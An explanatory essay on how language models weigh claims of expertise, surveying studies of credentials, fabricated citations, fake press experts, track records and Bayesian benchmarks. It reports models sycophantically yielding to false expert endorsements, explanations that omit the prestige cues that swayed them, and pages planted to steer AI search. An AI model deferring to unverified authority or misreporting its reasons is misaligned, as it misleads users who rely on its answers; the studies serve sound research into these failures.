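| Seo and colleagues | User, "an expert in this area" or not | Accuracy varied by at most 0.02 |
| Ping and colleagues | User, physician or layperson | Models gave in to 9.0% or 5.1% of challenges |
| Seo and colleagues | Third party, "an expert in this area" | A wrong endorsement lowered accuracy by 0.16 |
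| Joswin and colleagues | Third party, board-certified physician | A wrong endorsement left accuracy at 15 to 34% |

The first three results are more similar than they look, because a difference of four percentage points is small when models agree with the user 64% of the time but nearly doubles the rate when they seldom give in. Self-declared expertise therefore seems to have a modest effect on average, but it can have a large one in some models. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B, which Ping and colleagues tested, the rate rose from 9.8% for laypeople to 20.8% for physicians.

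This suggests that the user with the wall would sway many models more by writing "my brother-in-law is a structural engineer, and he says the wall can go" than by writing "I am a structural engineer". But the claim about the brother-in-law is just as easy to make and no easier to check, so a model that discounts self-declared titles but accepts reported ones can still be misled.

### Newer models

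In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested four commercial models from 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. These are the most recent models in any of these experiments, though both companies have since released newer ones. The researchers gave each model difficult multiple-choice questions it had already answered correctly, this time adding a claim that a wrong option was right. To make the claim tempting, they chose the wrong option that another model rated most plausible.

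Apparently credible sources, such as a professor of the subject or a standard textbook, changed the models' answers far more often than the user's own belief did. The user had more influence than a friend with no stated expertise. When a user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. The result of a lookup tool was particularly persuasive, and for most models a user's report of such a result was nearly as persuasive. That report is only the user's word, so here too the models gave an unchecked attribution much of the weight that the actual source would deserve.

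The researchers also tested whether the models were trying to please the user. They told a model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief had a similar effect in both cases, and separate checks showed that the models had understood who would see the answer. This suggests that at least some apparent flattery comes from the model giving too much weight to the user's assertion as evidence.

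In a further test, half of the suggestions were correct and would have fixed a mistake. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5 adopted them 21% and 27% of the time. Opus 5 is much harder to mislead, but it also passed up many corrections from sources it had reason to trust. On these figures, it is not clearly better than Sonnet 5 at trusting reliable sources more than unreliable ones, because it adopted fewer suggestions from both users and credible sources. Gemini-3.1-Pro's resistance to false "verified" notes raises the same question, since a model that rejects wrong notes might also reject right ones.

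An earlier paper, *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), found a different order of trust. It studied six widely used models in systems that look up documents before answering. When the user's information conflicted with the retrieved text, the models tended to favour the user, even when the user was wrong. The paper calls this "authority bias", although it has nothing to do with professional titles and is closer to what other researchers call sycophancy. The results may differ from those of 2026 partly because retrieved passages don't always come with an expert's name or the word "verified".

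### What happens inside the model

Joswin and colleagues also examined how a title changes the model's computation. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which revises the numerical state it receives from the layer below. A technique called the logit lens converts the state at any layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. Joswin and colleagues used it to track the probabilities of the correct answer and the endorsed wrong answer across the layers.

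When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, the probability of that answer stayed at least 0.05 above that of the correct one from layer 17 of 32 onward in Llama, layer 28 of 42 in Gemma and layer 29 of 36 in Qwen. In Gemma, the title had no measurable effect before that layer. Then the probability of the correct answer fell sharply and that of the endorsed answer rose sharply. When a lower-ranked person endorsed the same answer, it did not overtake the correct one. Rank seems to affect how strongly the endorsement overrides the correct answer, but not the layer at which this happens.

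The next experiment used probes, which are small programs trained to detect a particular fact from a model's internal state. Joswin and colleagues trained probes to identify the correct option from states recorded without any endorsement, then applied them to states recorded with the physician's hint. On questions where the hint had changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 0.9 to about 0.05 after the critical layer, below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. The probes remained almost perfectly accurate on questions where the hint had not changed the answer.

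Joswin and colleagues conclude that the title erases the model's knowledge of the correct answer, but the probes don't establish this. On these questions, the model chose the correct option when it had no hint, so a probe could score well by detecting which option the model was about to choose. Once the hint changed that choice, such a probe would pick the wrong option and score far below chance, as these did. The knowledge might remain elsewhere in the state, or in a form the probes had not learned to read.

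One of the paper's examples supports this. In it, Gemma reasoned in writing about a man with type 1 diabetes who had taken no insulin for three days. With and without the physician's hint, the model correctly worked out that his urine would be acidic and low in bicarbonate. But with the hint, it changed its final choice to an option in which bicarbonate was high. Since its reasoning was still correct, it had not lost the medical knowledge.

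In another example, Qwen's reasoning also changed. A newborn's nappies smelled of caramel, and when given no hint, Qwen recognised maple syrup urine disease, a metabolic disorder with that smell as a classic sign. After a physician endorsed the treatment for a different disorder, Qwen attributed the smell to that disorder instead. Joswin and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and do not report how common each kind is.

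Wang and colleagues also examined the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the user's stated level barely changed them. The states for intermediate and advanced users were almost identical, and those for beginners were close to both. In Joswin and colleagues' study, the states for the three lower ranks were also close together, while those for the physician differed, most clearly in Gemma. The models may therefore be responding more to a few powerful titles than to gradual differences in competence.

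An expert's credentials may also matter less than the assertion that follows them. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) invented experts with names and universities, had them endorse wrong answers, and estimated how much each word of the prompt contributed to the model's choice. In four of five models with about 8 billion parameters, the assertion accounted for a larger share of the expert's influence, relative to the biography, when the model chose the endorsed answer than when it did not. But the assertion itself mentioned a "renowned authority" and "the latest research", so the experiment did not fully separate the claim from the credentials. It also included no prompts without a biography, which would have shown how much the credentials added.

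A model's explanation of its choice doesn't reliably show whether signs of authority influenced it. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026), signs of prestige changed which paper GPT-5.4 recommended in 22.4% of cases, but only 8.3% of its explanations mentioned authority. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its recommendation in a similar 24.8% of cases but mentioned authority twice as often. A user who read only the explanations would think that prestige influenced GPT-5.4 much less than Claude.

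## Credentials, reputations and citations

A licence is better evidence than the words "I am a structural engineer" because people who knew the subject examined the holder before granting it. Goldman assumes that examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners consider fundamental to the field. Someone who can't work out the load on a beam will usually fail, so far more engineers than pretenders hold engineering licences. A licence that really belongs to the speaker therefore raises g, the chance that the speaker is genuine, to nearly 1.

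### Who certifies the certifiers

The examiners who grant a credential had to be examined by others, who had to be examined in turn. If every certificate depends on an earlier one, a novice has no way to tell which one to trust first. A guild of astrologers could set hard exams, train its own examiners and turn away most applicants, but its diploma would show only that the holder agrees with the guild.

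Goldman thinks something like this has happened in the mental health professions. He cites *House of Cards* (1994), an attack on those professions by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, as showing that their scientific expertise is very much in doubt despite all their credentials.

He proposes ending the regress by checking a few experts against results that outsiders can see. If those experts do well, a novice can extend some trust to the people they trained or vouched for, though less if the training was careless. This should work in structural engineering, since anyone can see whether a building has collapsed.

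Even sound credentials leave some disputes open. As Time points out, they are little help when experts with similar ones disagree.

### Anderson's ranking

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, ranks the people who might speak on a scientific question, from least to most expert:

1. Laypeople.
2. People with a bachelor's degree in science, or a professional degree in a distant applied science.
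3. Scientists with doctorates in other fields.
4. Scientists with doctorates in other fields whose skills bear on the question, such as a statistician judging the use of statistics.
5. Scientists with doctorates in the field itself.
6. Scientists who regularly publish peer-reviewed research in the field.
7. Scientists whose current findings other experts recognise and build on, which citation counts and major grants help to show.
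8. Leaders of the field, who have opened up new lines of research or developed standard methods, and who often hold its major prizes.

Anderson would give each level more weight than the one before, with especially steep increases over the last three. She also wants people to check whether experts are honest and whether they answer their critics.

She thinks that anyone with a high-school education and basic search skills can apply the ranking, because biographies and publication lists are on the web. She doesn't expect people to look beyond the first few results of a simple Google search and the prominent links from them. In her test case, climate change, a search for "global warming" led to a Wikipedia article, and from there to reports and surveys showing what climate scientists believed. *Second-order assessment of scientific expert claims* disputes that this is easy for laypeople and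 argues that experts should carry more of the burden when they address the public.

A model with a search tool has fewer of these difficulties, since it can read a long publication list in seconds. But Anderson designed the ranking for research science. It has no obvious place for an engineer who has inspected a thousand houses but never published a paper, though that engineer may judge a kitchen wall better than a professor who studies skyscrapers.

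### Four checks for a model

Before a model can rank a credential, it has to establish that there is one. It could proceed in four steps:

1. Extract the claimed credential from the text, including any name, institution, licence number or publication.
2. Check that the body, person or paper exists.
3. Check that the field matches the question.
4. Check that the credential belongs to the speaker.

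In the message about the wall, "a structural engineer with twenty years' practice" comes with no name, firm or licensing body, so the model has nothing to look up. The model can ask for these details, and an honest engineer can easily supply them.

Without a search tool, the model can check whether something exists only by comparing it with what it learned in training. Not recognizing something is stronger evidence against it if the training text was likely to mention it. Training text rarely mentions most local engineers, so an unfamiliar name is hardly evidence against one. An unfamiliar international agreement that supposedly founded a branch of science is more suspect, because a model that knows the science should have come across it.

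Baxi (2025), in *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)*, tested how models respond to invented authorities. An AI interviewer asked a model to explain a familiar concept, such as natural selection, then to give an example and a checkable detail. The fourth question introduced a fiction, such as a Professor Eleanor Vance of the Zurich Institute for Theoretical Biology, or a claim that the "1887 Copenhagen Accords" had first formalised the concept. The fifth tested whether the model would elaborate on the fiction.

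Baxi ran 360 of these conversations with nine models, most of them from 2025, and had three other models score the answers for factual accuracy from 0 to 1. Only 18% of answers scored below 0.5 after the fictitious item appeared. The scores don't show how much a professor's title affected the answers, because the fictitious items also included documents and technical concepts. Baxi concedes that a model may answer as if a false premise were true without believing it.

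The test's overall ranking of models is hard to trust. Baxi writes that rejecting the inventions strongly predicted a high overall score, but the reported correlation is −0.82. By the paper's own definitions, models that were more accurate about the inventions tended to rank lower. The formula for the overall score divides by a quantity that includes factual accuracy on the less coherent answers, so accuracy there lowers a model's score. GPT-5 scored 0.98 for accuracy on those answers and was labelled "brittle" in the ranking.

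### Invented experts in the press

Newspapers have also failed to check whether experts exist. In April 2025 the British trade publication Press Gazette investigated several people whom journalists had quoted as experts. One was "Rebecca Leigh", a supposed biochemist who had sent a journalist a detailed comment on the carbon footprint of avocados. Waugh (2025) reports in *Virtual reality* that she had also commented on business degrees and music streaming. When Press Gazette asked her for a photograph with a hand in front of her face, which was then hard to fake with an image generator, she stopped replying. The essay-writing company that carried her profile said the name and photograph were not real.

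Another was Barbara Santini, described as a psychologist, whose comments had appeared in *Vogue*, *The Guardian* and a BBC article. UK professional registers did not list her. She said she was unable to take calls and offered no proof of her qualifications. Press Gazette at first made no claim about whether she was real, but by January 2026 it had concluded that she did not exist. *Named* (Waugh, 2026) listed more than 50 apparently fake experts who had featured over 1,000 times in the British media.

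More than 20 of the experts came from three related companies, including the tradesman-finding site MyJobQuote, and gave advice on subjects from interior design to gardening. Nobody could find a way to hire them. The businesses behind such experts mostly want links from newspaper websites, because the links raise their own sites in search results.

To estimate how common the practice was, Waugh and Ponsford (2026), in *Faces of fakery*, looked at 250 articles quoting experts in five British newspapers. They found 24 experts who did not exist, whom they could not trace, or whom the article had not named. That is nearly 10%, but the rate elsewhere is probably lower because they chose papers that had all published fake experts before. The investigation also raised a false alarm about a relationships expert, partly because her photograph matched one of a pornographic actress. Press Gazette took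 her off its list after her employer said that it had not supplied the picture.

More cases appeared in 2026. In June, Techdirt reported that a website had quoted five non-existent employees of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, within two months. The group could expose them because it knew its own staff. In September, Press Gazette exposed another fake expert, as Waugh (2026) reports in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*.

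In most of these cases, investigators checked evidence outside the message. They searched a register, contacted an employer, ran an image search or made a live request that the supposed expert could not meet. They seldom needed to judge whether the advice was good. Software that detects AI-written text also flagged many of the comments, but real experts may use AI to write too. A model can search a register but usually can't phone an employer, so it lacks some of the methods that worked best.

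### Experts outside their field

Suppose the user with the wall supplies a name and licence number, and the register lists an electrical engineer. The user would then be one of the trespassers mentioned earlier. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) gives the example of Linus Pauling, who won Nobel prizes for chemistry and for peace and later promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Researchers tested the therapy and did not find the effects he promised. Pauling would have been at the top of Anderson's ranking for chemistry, but no higher than the third or fourth level for cancer treatment.

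Ballantyne treats a field as a set of questions, which can be much narrower than a profession, so comparing a job title with a topic is only a rough check. Some questions, which Ballantyne calls "hybridized", also need evidence or skills from several fields. One example is whether a wall can be removed. A structural engineer can say whether it carries a load but may know little about asbestos in the plaster. A model should divide such a question into parts and count the credential only for the part it covers.

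Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassing on another field is defensible more often than most philosophers recognise, provided the outsiders have relevant skills and evidence and know how and to whom they should defer. A mismatch between a credential and the question should therefore reduce the credential's weight, but not always to zero. An electrical engineer who thinks the wall is a partition deserves more trust if they want a structural engineer to confirm it than if they see no need. Waugh and Ponsford found plainer mismatches in the press, including an e-commerce expert from a carpet company who gave advice on pest control.

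### Whose licence it is

If the register lists a structural engineer under that name and number, the licence exists, but the person typing may not be the one who holds it. Where registers are public, an impostor can copy a real engineer's details in a minute.

In the earlier example, 95 people said they were structural engineers, and 50 were telling the truth. Suppose the model asks each for a name and licence number, and 45 of the engineers and 9 of the pretenders give details that match the register. Among those who pass, g, the share who are engineers, is 45 out of 54, or 0.83. The model's belief that the wall carries no load then rises from 0.20 to 0.49, compared with 0.35 from the claim alone. But if 36 of the pretenders pass by copying a licence, g falls to 0.56 and belief reaches only 0.36, almost the same as without the check.

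Impostors can exploit the reputations of real people. Chernova (2026), in *Something is rotten in the state of Science Writing*, describes an impostor who pitched articles as the science journalist Caroline Williams and had one published in *Science*. The impostor also contacted people Williams had worked with. Checking that Williams existed, wrote about science and had a good record would only have made the pitch more convincing. The impersonation was discovered after other pitches happened to reach an editor at *Nature* who knew her.

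Video can mislead in the same way. Full Fact's *How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements* describes footage of a real professor's conference talk, altered so that he appeared to explain "thermometer leg", a supposed symptom of menopause. The real talk was about health differences between the north and south of England. He is not a menopause expert, so checking his field would have raised doubts even for someone who believed the video was real.

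Confirming that a licence belongs to the speaker requires a channel that the speaker doesn't control, such as the telephone number listed in the register. A company that runs a chatbot can do this when people open accounts, but the model rarely can during a conversation.

### Citations and prestigious journals

A citation lends a claim the reputation of an author or journal, and it needs similar checks. The paper has to exist and support the claim, and a real expert's credentials don't guarantee either. Mosby's *Why you must verify AI-generated content in your expert report* describes a court that excluded the testimony of an expert on AI and misinformation because it cited two academic articles that an AI had made up.

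*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) measured how citations affect models' answers. Its test set, AuthorityBench, contains 220,564 prompts about law, medicine, science and general knowledge. The prompts pair true and false claims with real and fabricated citations in equal numbers. A citation counts as real if the publication exists, even if it comes from a different field from the claim, as half of the citations do.

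Averaged over true and false claims, adding a citation of either kind raised the error rate of all seven models. The worst combination was a true claim with a fabricated citation. This table shows how a fabricated citation changed the error rate on true claims, in percentage points:

| Model | Change in error rate on true claims |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +22.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +19.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +15.0 |
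| Gemma 4 31B | +10.2 |
| Phi-4 Mini | +3.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +3.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +3.2 |

Khurana and colleagues describe this as a failure under "authority pressure", but deference can't be the whole explanation, because the citations supported true claims. On false claims, fabricated citations made Llama, Claude and GPT more accurate, by 6.5 points for Claude and 13.9 for Llama. Those three models seem to have become more likely to reject any claim with a citation attached, which helped when the claim was false and hurt when it was true. This resembles the mistake of treating a false credential as evidence about the claim itself. For the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, fabricated citations raised error rates on false claims too. The scoring leaves some doubt about all of this, because another model marked only whether each answer contained an error. An answer that denied a true claim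 could receive the same mark as one that accepted the claim but invented details about the cited study.

The journal's prestige hardly mattered. The researchers sorted journals and other outlets into four levels of prestige, and each model's error rates for fabricated citations differed by only 0.5 to 3.7 points between levels, in no consistent order.

Prestige had a larger effect in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*. For each research question, eight models each recommended one of ten computer-science papers. The researchers then swapped details such as authors, journals or conferences, and citation counts between high- and low-ranking papers, leaving titles and abstracts unchanged. This changed 39.2% of recommendations overall and 63.2% of those from Llama-3.1-8B. In a pilot with three small models, the journal or conference had the most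 influence and the authors' institution almost none. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) varied journal and institution separately and also found journal prestige to be the dominant signal.

These figures show that prestige affects models' recommendations, but they show less clearly that models favor papers with more prestigious credentials. When the researchers gave middle-ranking papers inflated credentials, the models chose those papers 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.6% expected by chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance. The models ran at their default settings, under which the same prompt can produce different answers, so some recommendations would probably have changed even if the credentials had not. Firmly telling the models to ignore prestige cut the share of changed recommendations from 44.2% to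 31.4%, while a milder instruction slightly increased it in the three commercial models.

The two experiments used different tasks, which may explain much of the conflict between their results. In AuthorityBench, a model saw one source and judged one claim, often with prior knowledge of the subject. In the recommendation study, it chose among ten papers, several of which might have suited the question, so a small difference in prestige could decide the choice.

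Using prestige isn't always a bias, either. An abstract rarely shows whether an experiment was sound, and acceptance by a demanding journal is some evidence that it was. *Prestige over merit* (2025) makes a similar point about authors' institutions, which can carry information about resources and past work, and uses "bias" only for cases where the cue carries no information about the work. By that standard, some of the changed recommendations may have been reasonable, since the models could not have detected that the details were false.

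### What a search tool adds

A model with a search tool can open a licensing board's register, find a cited article and read its conclusions. Such searches could have exposed the two invented articles in the court case and shown that no professional register listed Barbara Santini. They work less well against people who plant pages for the search to find.

Anderson's test relies on the first few search results, which the businesses behind the fake experts were trying to influence. A model that looked up one of those experts would find quotations in well-known newspapers. These might look like independent confirmation, but each might show only that a journalist had accepted an emailed comment. Articles under a person's own name are not conclusive either. *Four Financial Journalists Accused of Being Fake AI-Generated Puppets That Shill Crypto* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports doubts about the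 existence of four writers published by outlets including *Forbes* and HuffPost. *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) reports that invented researchers have entered the academic record too.

Planted pages may not need to be on reputable sites to influence a model. Khurana and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Schuster, Gautam and Markert, which found that models prefer information that institutions corroborate, but that repetition by less credible sources can reverse this preference. Evidence is mixed on whether writing pages specially for AI search works. The paper-recommendation study cites one experiment in which adding citations, statistics and quotations to a page made it up to 40% more visible in AI-written answers, and another in which such methods mostly did worse than ordinary search optimisation.

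A model should consider who can put a name on a page. Only a licensing board can add an engineer to its register, whereas anyone can write a biography for their own website. Ten newspaper quotations that all come from one company's press releases deserve little more weight than one. Absence from a register can also be stronger evidence than presence. Where the law requires a licence, someone missing from a complete register is probably not licensed there, but someone who gives a listed name may have copied it.

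For the wall, the model could suggest that the engineer sign the structural calculations and send them to the local building authority. Many places require this before anyone removes a load-bearing wall. An impostor would have to forge an engineer's signature on a document that an official will read.

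## Track records

Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence a novice can get, because it shows how often an engineer has been right, while a licence shows only that examiners once approved of the engineer.

His proposal requires a novice to count an expert's correct answers without knowing what the correct answers are. Goldman replies that many of them become plain later. If an expert forecasts an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, people there will be able to see on the day whether the forecast was right. If someone keeps making such predictions correctly, a novice can conclude that the person has some way of knowing that others lack, without understanding what it is. Similarly, most people can't say what will fix a broken air conditioner, but they can tell when it is running again.

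Goldman adds that luck can't explain many of these successes, because the questions have too many possible answers. A doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines, and the people who planned the first moon landing chose among indefinitely many sequences of steps. But whether a wall carries a load is a yes/no question, so a guesser is right half the time and a single success is weak evidence of expertise.

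An engineer's track record on whether walls can be removed will mostly cover the times the engineer said yes, because taking the wall out tests that claim. When the engineer says that a wall must stay, the homeowner usually leaves it alone and nobody finds out whether the advice was right.

### What a record is worth

Suppose that, before seeing any record, a model treats every level of accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After k correct answers out of n, the speaker's expected accuracy is (k + 1)/(n + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. For 18 correct answers out of 20, this gives 19/22, or 0.86, and a likelihood ratio of 0.86/0.14, or 6.3. If the model starts with a probability of 0.20 that the wall carries no load, the speaker's word raises it to 0.61. A verified engineer's word raised it slightly less, to 0.59, when engineers were right 85% of the time.

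For 10 correct answers out of 20, the expected accuracy is 11/22, or 0.5. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the belief stays at 0.20.

The same formula gives 0.86 for five correct answers out of five, which seems too high. The problem is its starting assumption that very accurate speakers are common. In the earlier example, only one person in ten was an engineer. If engineers are right 85% of the time and everyone else guesses, a speaker with five out of five has a 0.61 chance of being an engineer, and their word raises the belief about the wall to only 0.38. With 18 out of 20, the chance is above 0.99 and the belief reaches 0.58. The starting assumption therefore greatly affects how much the short record is worth, but has little effect on the longer one.

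Short records are most misleading when someone picks the best of many. If 30 people all guess, there is a 61% chance that at least one gets five out of five right, but only a 0.6% chance that at least one gets 18 or more out of 20.

### Easy questions, missing failures and probabilities

A long record can also fail to show expertise. If 90% of the walls in a neighbourhood carry a load, someone who says "load-bearing" every time will average 18 out of 20 without being able to tell which walls do. Selective reporting can produce the same score. Someone who guesses at random on 36 walls will get about 18 right, and can report 18 out of 20 by leaving out 16 of the failures.

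Records can understate expertise too. The philosopher Huang points out in *Track Records* that a top scientist may work only on extremely difficult questions and so be wrong more often than a weaker colleague. Experts may also prefer to talk about controversial matters, because the public has little interest in what everyone in the field accepts.

Counting right and wrong answers ignores how sure the expert was. The usual remedy is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, although some researchers subtract the score from 1 so that higher is better. Someone who says there is a 0.9 chance that a wall carries no load scores 0.01 if that turns out to be true and 0.81 if it turns out to be false. Someone who always says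 0.5 scores 0.25.

Lower scores are better, and forecasters can expect the lowest score when they report the probability they believe. A person who thinks the chance is 0.7 can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 0.7, 0.25 by saying 0.5, and 0.30 by saying 1.

People can still get a good Brier score by answering easy questions. In the neighbourhood where 10% of walls carry no load, someone who knows only that figure and repeats it for every house scores 0.09. An engineer who works where half the walls carry no load, is right 85% of the time and states 85% confidence scores 0.13, which is worse, despite knowing far more. Brier scores can therefore be compared only between people who answered the same questions, or after adjusting for how well a forecaster with no special knowledge would have done.

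### When perfect records mislead

Laypeople seldom see an expert's past claims and often couldn't judge them if they did. Huang argues that track records can mislead even without these obstacles, and supports this with a simulation. A community of agents tries to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every agent tosses the coin once and can see how well the others have predicted the tosses so far. The agents differ in how carelessly they reason from the evidence and in how much they listen to others. Each listens only to the agents with the best records, from the top 5% for the choosiest to the top half for the least choosy.

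Huang compared this community with one whose agents ranked each other the same way but formed their opinions only from their own tosses. Over 600 runs, the agents who listened to top scorers were less accurate on average. Their community also became worse at recognising its experts, since the agents consulted most were less likely to be the accurate ones.

After a few coin tosses, some agents lead the ranking by chance, and their errors spread to everyone who consults them. By the time the records contain enough tosses to be informative, the agents' opinions are too similar for the records to show who is more accurate. In Huang's example, a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and two agents estimate that probability at 0.70 and 0.72. Their average Brier scores differ by 0.0004, and it would take more than 8,000 tosses to distinguish that gap clearly from chance.

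Agents became much more accurate when they ignored each other for the first 50 rounds and only then consulted the top scorers. Having half of them choose whom to consult at random helped less, because those agents sometimes listened to poor forecasters.

Early luck is as much a danger for a language model as for Huang's agents, and the five-out-of-five example shows how large that danger can be. The later convergence happens only if the people with records also copy one another. An engineer who judges walls by inspecting them isn't doing that, but users who get an opinion from a chatbot and later offer it back as their own might be.

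Other simulations have given more hopeful results. Huang describes a model by Bruner and Holman in which agents slowly learn whom to consult and see only the successes of those they have already consulted. The most reliable agents end up studying the world directly while the others consult them. Track records can therefore work well in a community that doesn't rush to follow the early leaders.

### How far models let a record reach

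Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, had six language models read about a fictional village, Harrow, where two men, Oren and Teo, forecast the state of the river each week. A twenty-week log showed each forecast beside the outcome. One man had been right 18 times and the other 10, and Guan varied which man had the better record.

Each model then rated claims from 0 to 100 for how likely they were to be true. Some were new river forecasts. Others explained events in the village, with a natural and a spiritual explanation for each of eight events. A summer fever, for example, came either from the goat pens or from the spirits of a burial ground. Guan presented each claim as coming from the better forecaster, from the worse one or from nobody. The table shows how many more points a claim received when the better forecaster made it instead of the worse one:

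| Model | New river forecast | Natural cause | Spiritual cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

All six models used the record to judge new forecasts. If a model starts at 50, Laplace's rule gives 86 when the better forecaster makes the claim and 50 when the worse one does, a gap of 36 points. Four models came within 8 points of that gap. GPT-5 had a much smaller gap, perhaps because it misread the log. When asked how many times the better forecaster had been right, it answered 14.25 on average instead of 18, and the rule would give a gap of 19 points for that count.

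Five models gave the better forecaster extra credit on natural causes but hardly any on spiritual ones. Guan concentrates on this boundary, but how far the credit spread within the natural world is just as striking. A man who forecasts a river well has not shown that he knows about goats, orchard blight or why a bell cracked, yet GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 gave him about as much extra credit on those subjects as on the river. Some transfer would be justified, because the record might show that he is a careful observer in general. Full transfer looks like the mistake of trusting experts outside their field, except that the trust rests on a record instead of a credential. Llama made the opposite mistake and gave him no extra credit even on other facts about the same river, such as whether the ford used to be deeper.

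The models may have ignored the record for spiritual causes only because they rated such causes as almost impossible. Unendorsed spiritual claims scored between 0 and 7, leaving little room for a worse source to lower them. To check, Guan asked the models to answer as lifelong residents of a village where everyone knows that spirits exist, which raised those scores to between 26 and 63. The gap between natural and spiritual causes remained in the two Claude models and GPT-5, and a smaller one in DeepSeek. It disappeared in Qwen, which now gave the better forecaster an advantage of 18.4 points on spiritual causes and 14.8 on natural ones. Guan collected only one answer per prompt here, so small differences mean little.

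The models' trust also depended on how the better forecaster explained his method. In some prompts he said that he read a marked post in the water every morning, and in others that a river spirit showed him what would happen. His record was the same in both. His advantage on natural causes was smaller in every model when he credited the spirit instead of the post. It fell from 22.9 points to 7.9 in Sonnet and from 11.5 to −4.7 in GPT-5, which then trusted him slightly less than the man who was right half the time. Crediting the spirit added almost nothing to his advantage on spiritual causes.

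Haiku and Qwen cut the forecaster's advantage at least as much when he credited "an intuitive sense" of the river as when he credited the river spirit, so the reason may be the lack of a checkable method more than the spirit itself. Sonnet, answering as a village resident, was the only clear case in which the forecaster's method gave him an advantage on a new subject. There, the reliable forecaster's advantage on spiritual causes was 20.8 points if he credited the spirit and 2.0 if he credited the post.

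### A record against a title

A speaker may have an impressive title and a poor record. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested which influences models more in *Who Convinced Whom?*, a study of debates between models. These debates often left the models sharing the same errors. For the test, the researchers gave each of three open models a question, its own earlier answer, and a message arguing for a different answer. They added a note describing the message's author as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, and that person's track record "on questions like this" as strong, poor or unknown.

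The researchers measured how far each description shifted the model towards the new answer. Their figures are on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts them into multiples of the odds that the model would prefer the new answer to its old one:

| Model | Strong record instead of poor | Professor instead of member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4 | 1.0 |
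| Gemma-4-E4B | 6.7 | 2.2 |

The record mattered more than the title in Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Attributing a message to a professor with a poor record, rather than to an author with no description, multiplied the odds by 0.8 in Qwen and by about 0.4 in the other two. The title's advantage disappeared among authors with poor records: being a professor made no measurable difference in Qwen and slightly reduced the author's influence in Llama and Gemma.

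In their text, Batra and colleagues present their main numbers as effects of changing the description. In a caption, they attribute the same numbers to a different experiment, in which they copied part of the model's internal state from one prompt into another. It is therefore unclear which experiment produced the numbers. The finding that the record had more influence still seems reliable, because it also held when the researchers adjusted the copied differences to the same size.

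This order of priority is sensible because a record on similar questions is more directly relevant to the answer than a job is. But the models were given only the words "strong track record", without a list or count of answers.

### When the stated accuracy is a number

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) told two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, the exact probability that an independent predictor was correct. They also told the models which option the predictor had chosen, and that when it was wrong, it chose at random among the three wrong options. Each model answered 200 questions many times, reasoning in writing before each answer.

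With four options the likelihood ratio differs from the yes/no case. A predictor with accuracy r names the right option with probability r and any particular wrong one with probability (1 − r)/3, so its prediction should multiply the odds on the named option by 3r/(1 − r). At 25%, which is chance, the odds should not change. Below 25% they should fall, and a predictor that is never right rules its option out. The table compares this Bayesian benchmark with the models' average shifts, again converted from logarithms:

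| Stated accuracy | Benchmark | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 4.9 | 14.8 |
| 50% | 3 | 5.0 | 18.0 |
| 75% | 9 | 5.4 | 27.1 |
| 95% | 57 | 6.8 | 54.0 |

Both models moved towards the prediction at every stated accuracy. Qwen chose the named option 49% of the time without a prediction and 79% of the time when told that a predictor who was never right had named it. Its response to the 95% predictor was close to the benchmark, but mainly because it responded strongly to every predictor. Gemma hardly distinguished between predictors who were right 5% and 95% of the time.

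The models could move away from an option when someone in the prompt rejected it directly. When a professor thought the answer was "not" a given option, its odds fell to roughly a twentieth in Qwen and a fifth in Gemma. But they did not infer from a source's bad record that they should move away from the option it suggested. Even a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised the odds of the suggested option by about half, and a hint from the user's dog multiplied them by 11 in Qwen and 8 in Gemma.

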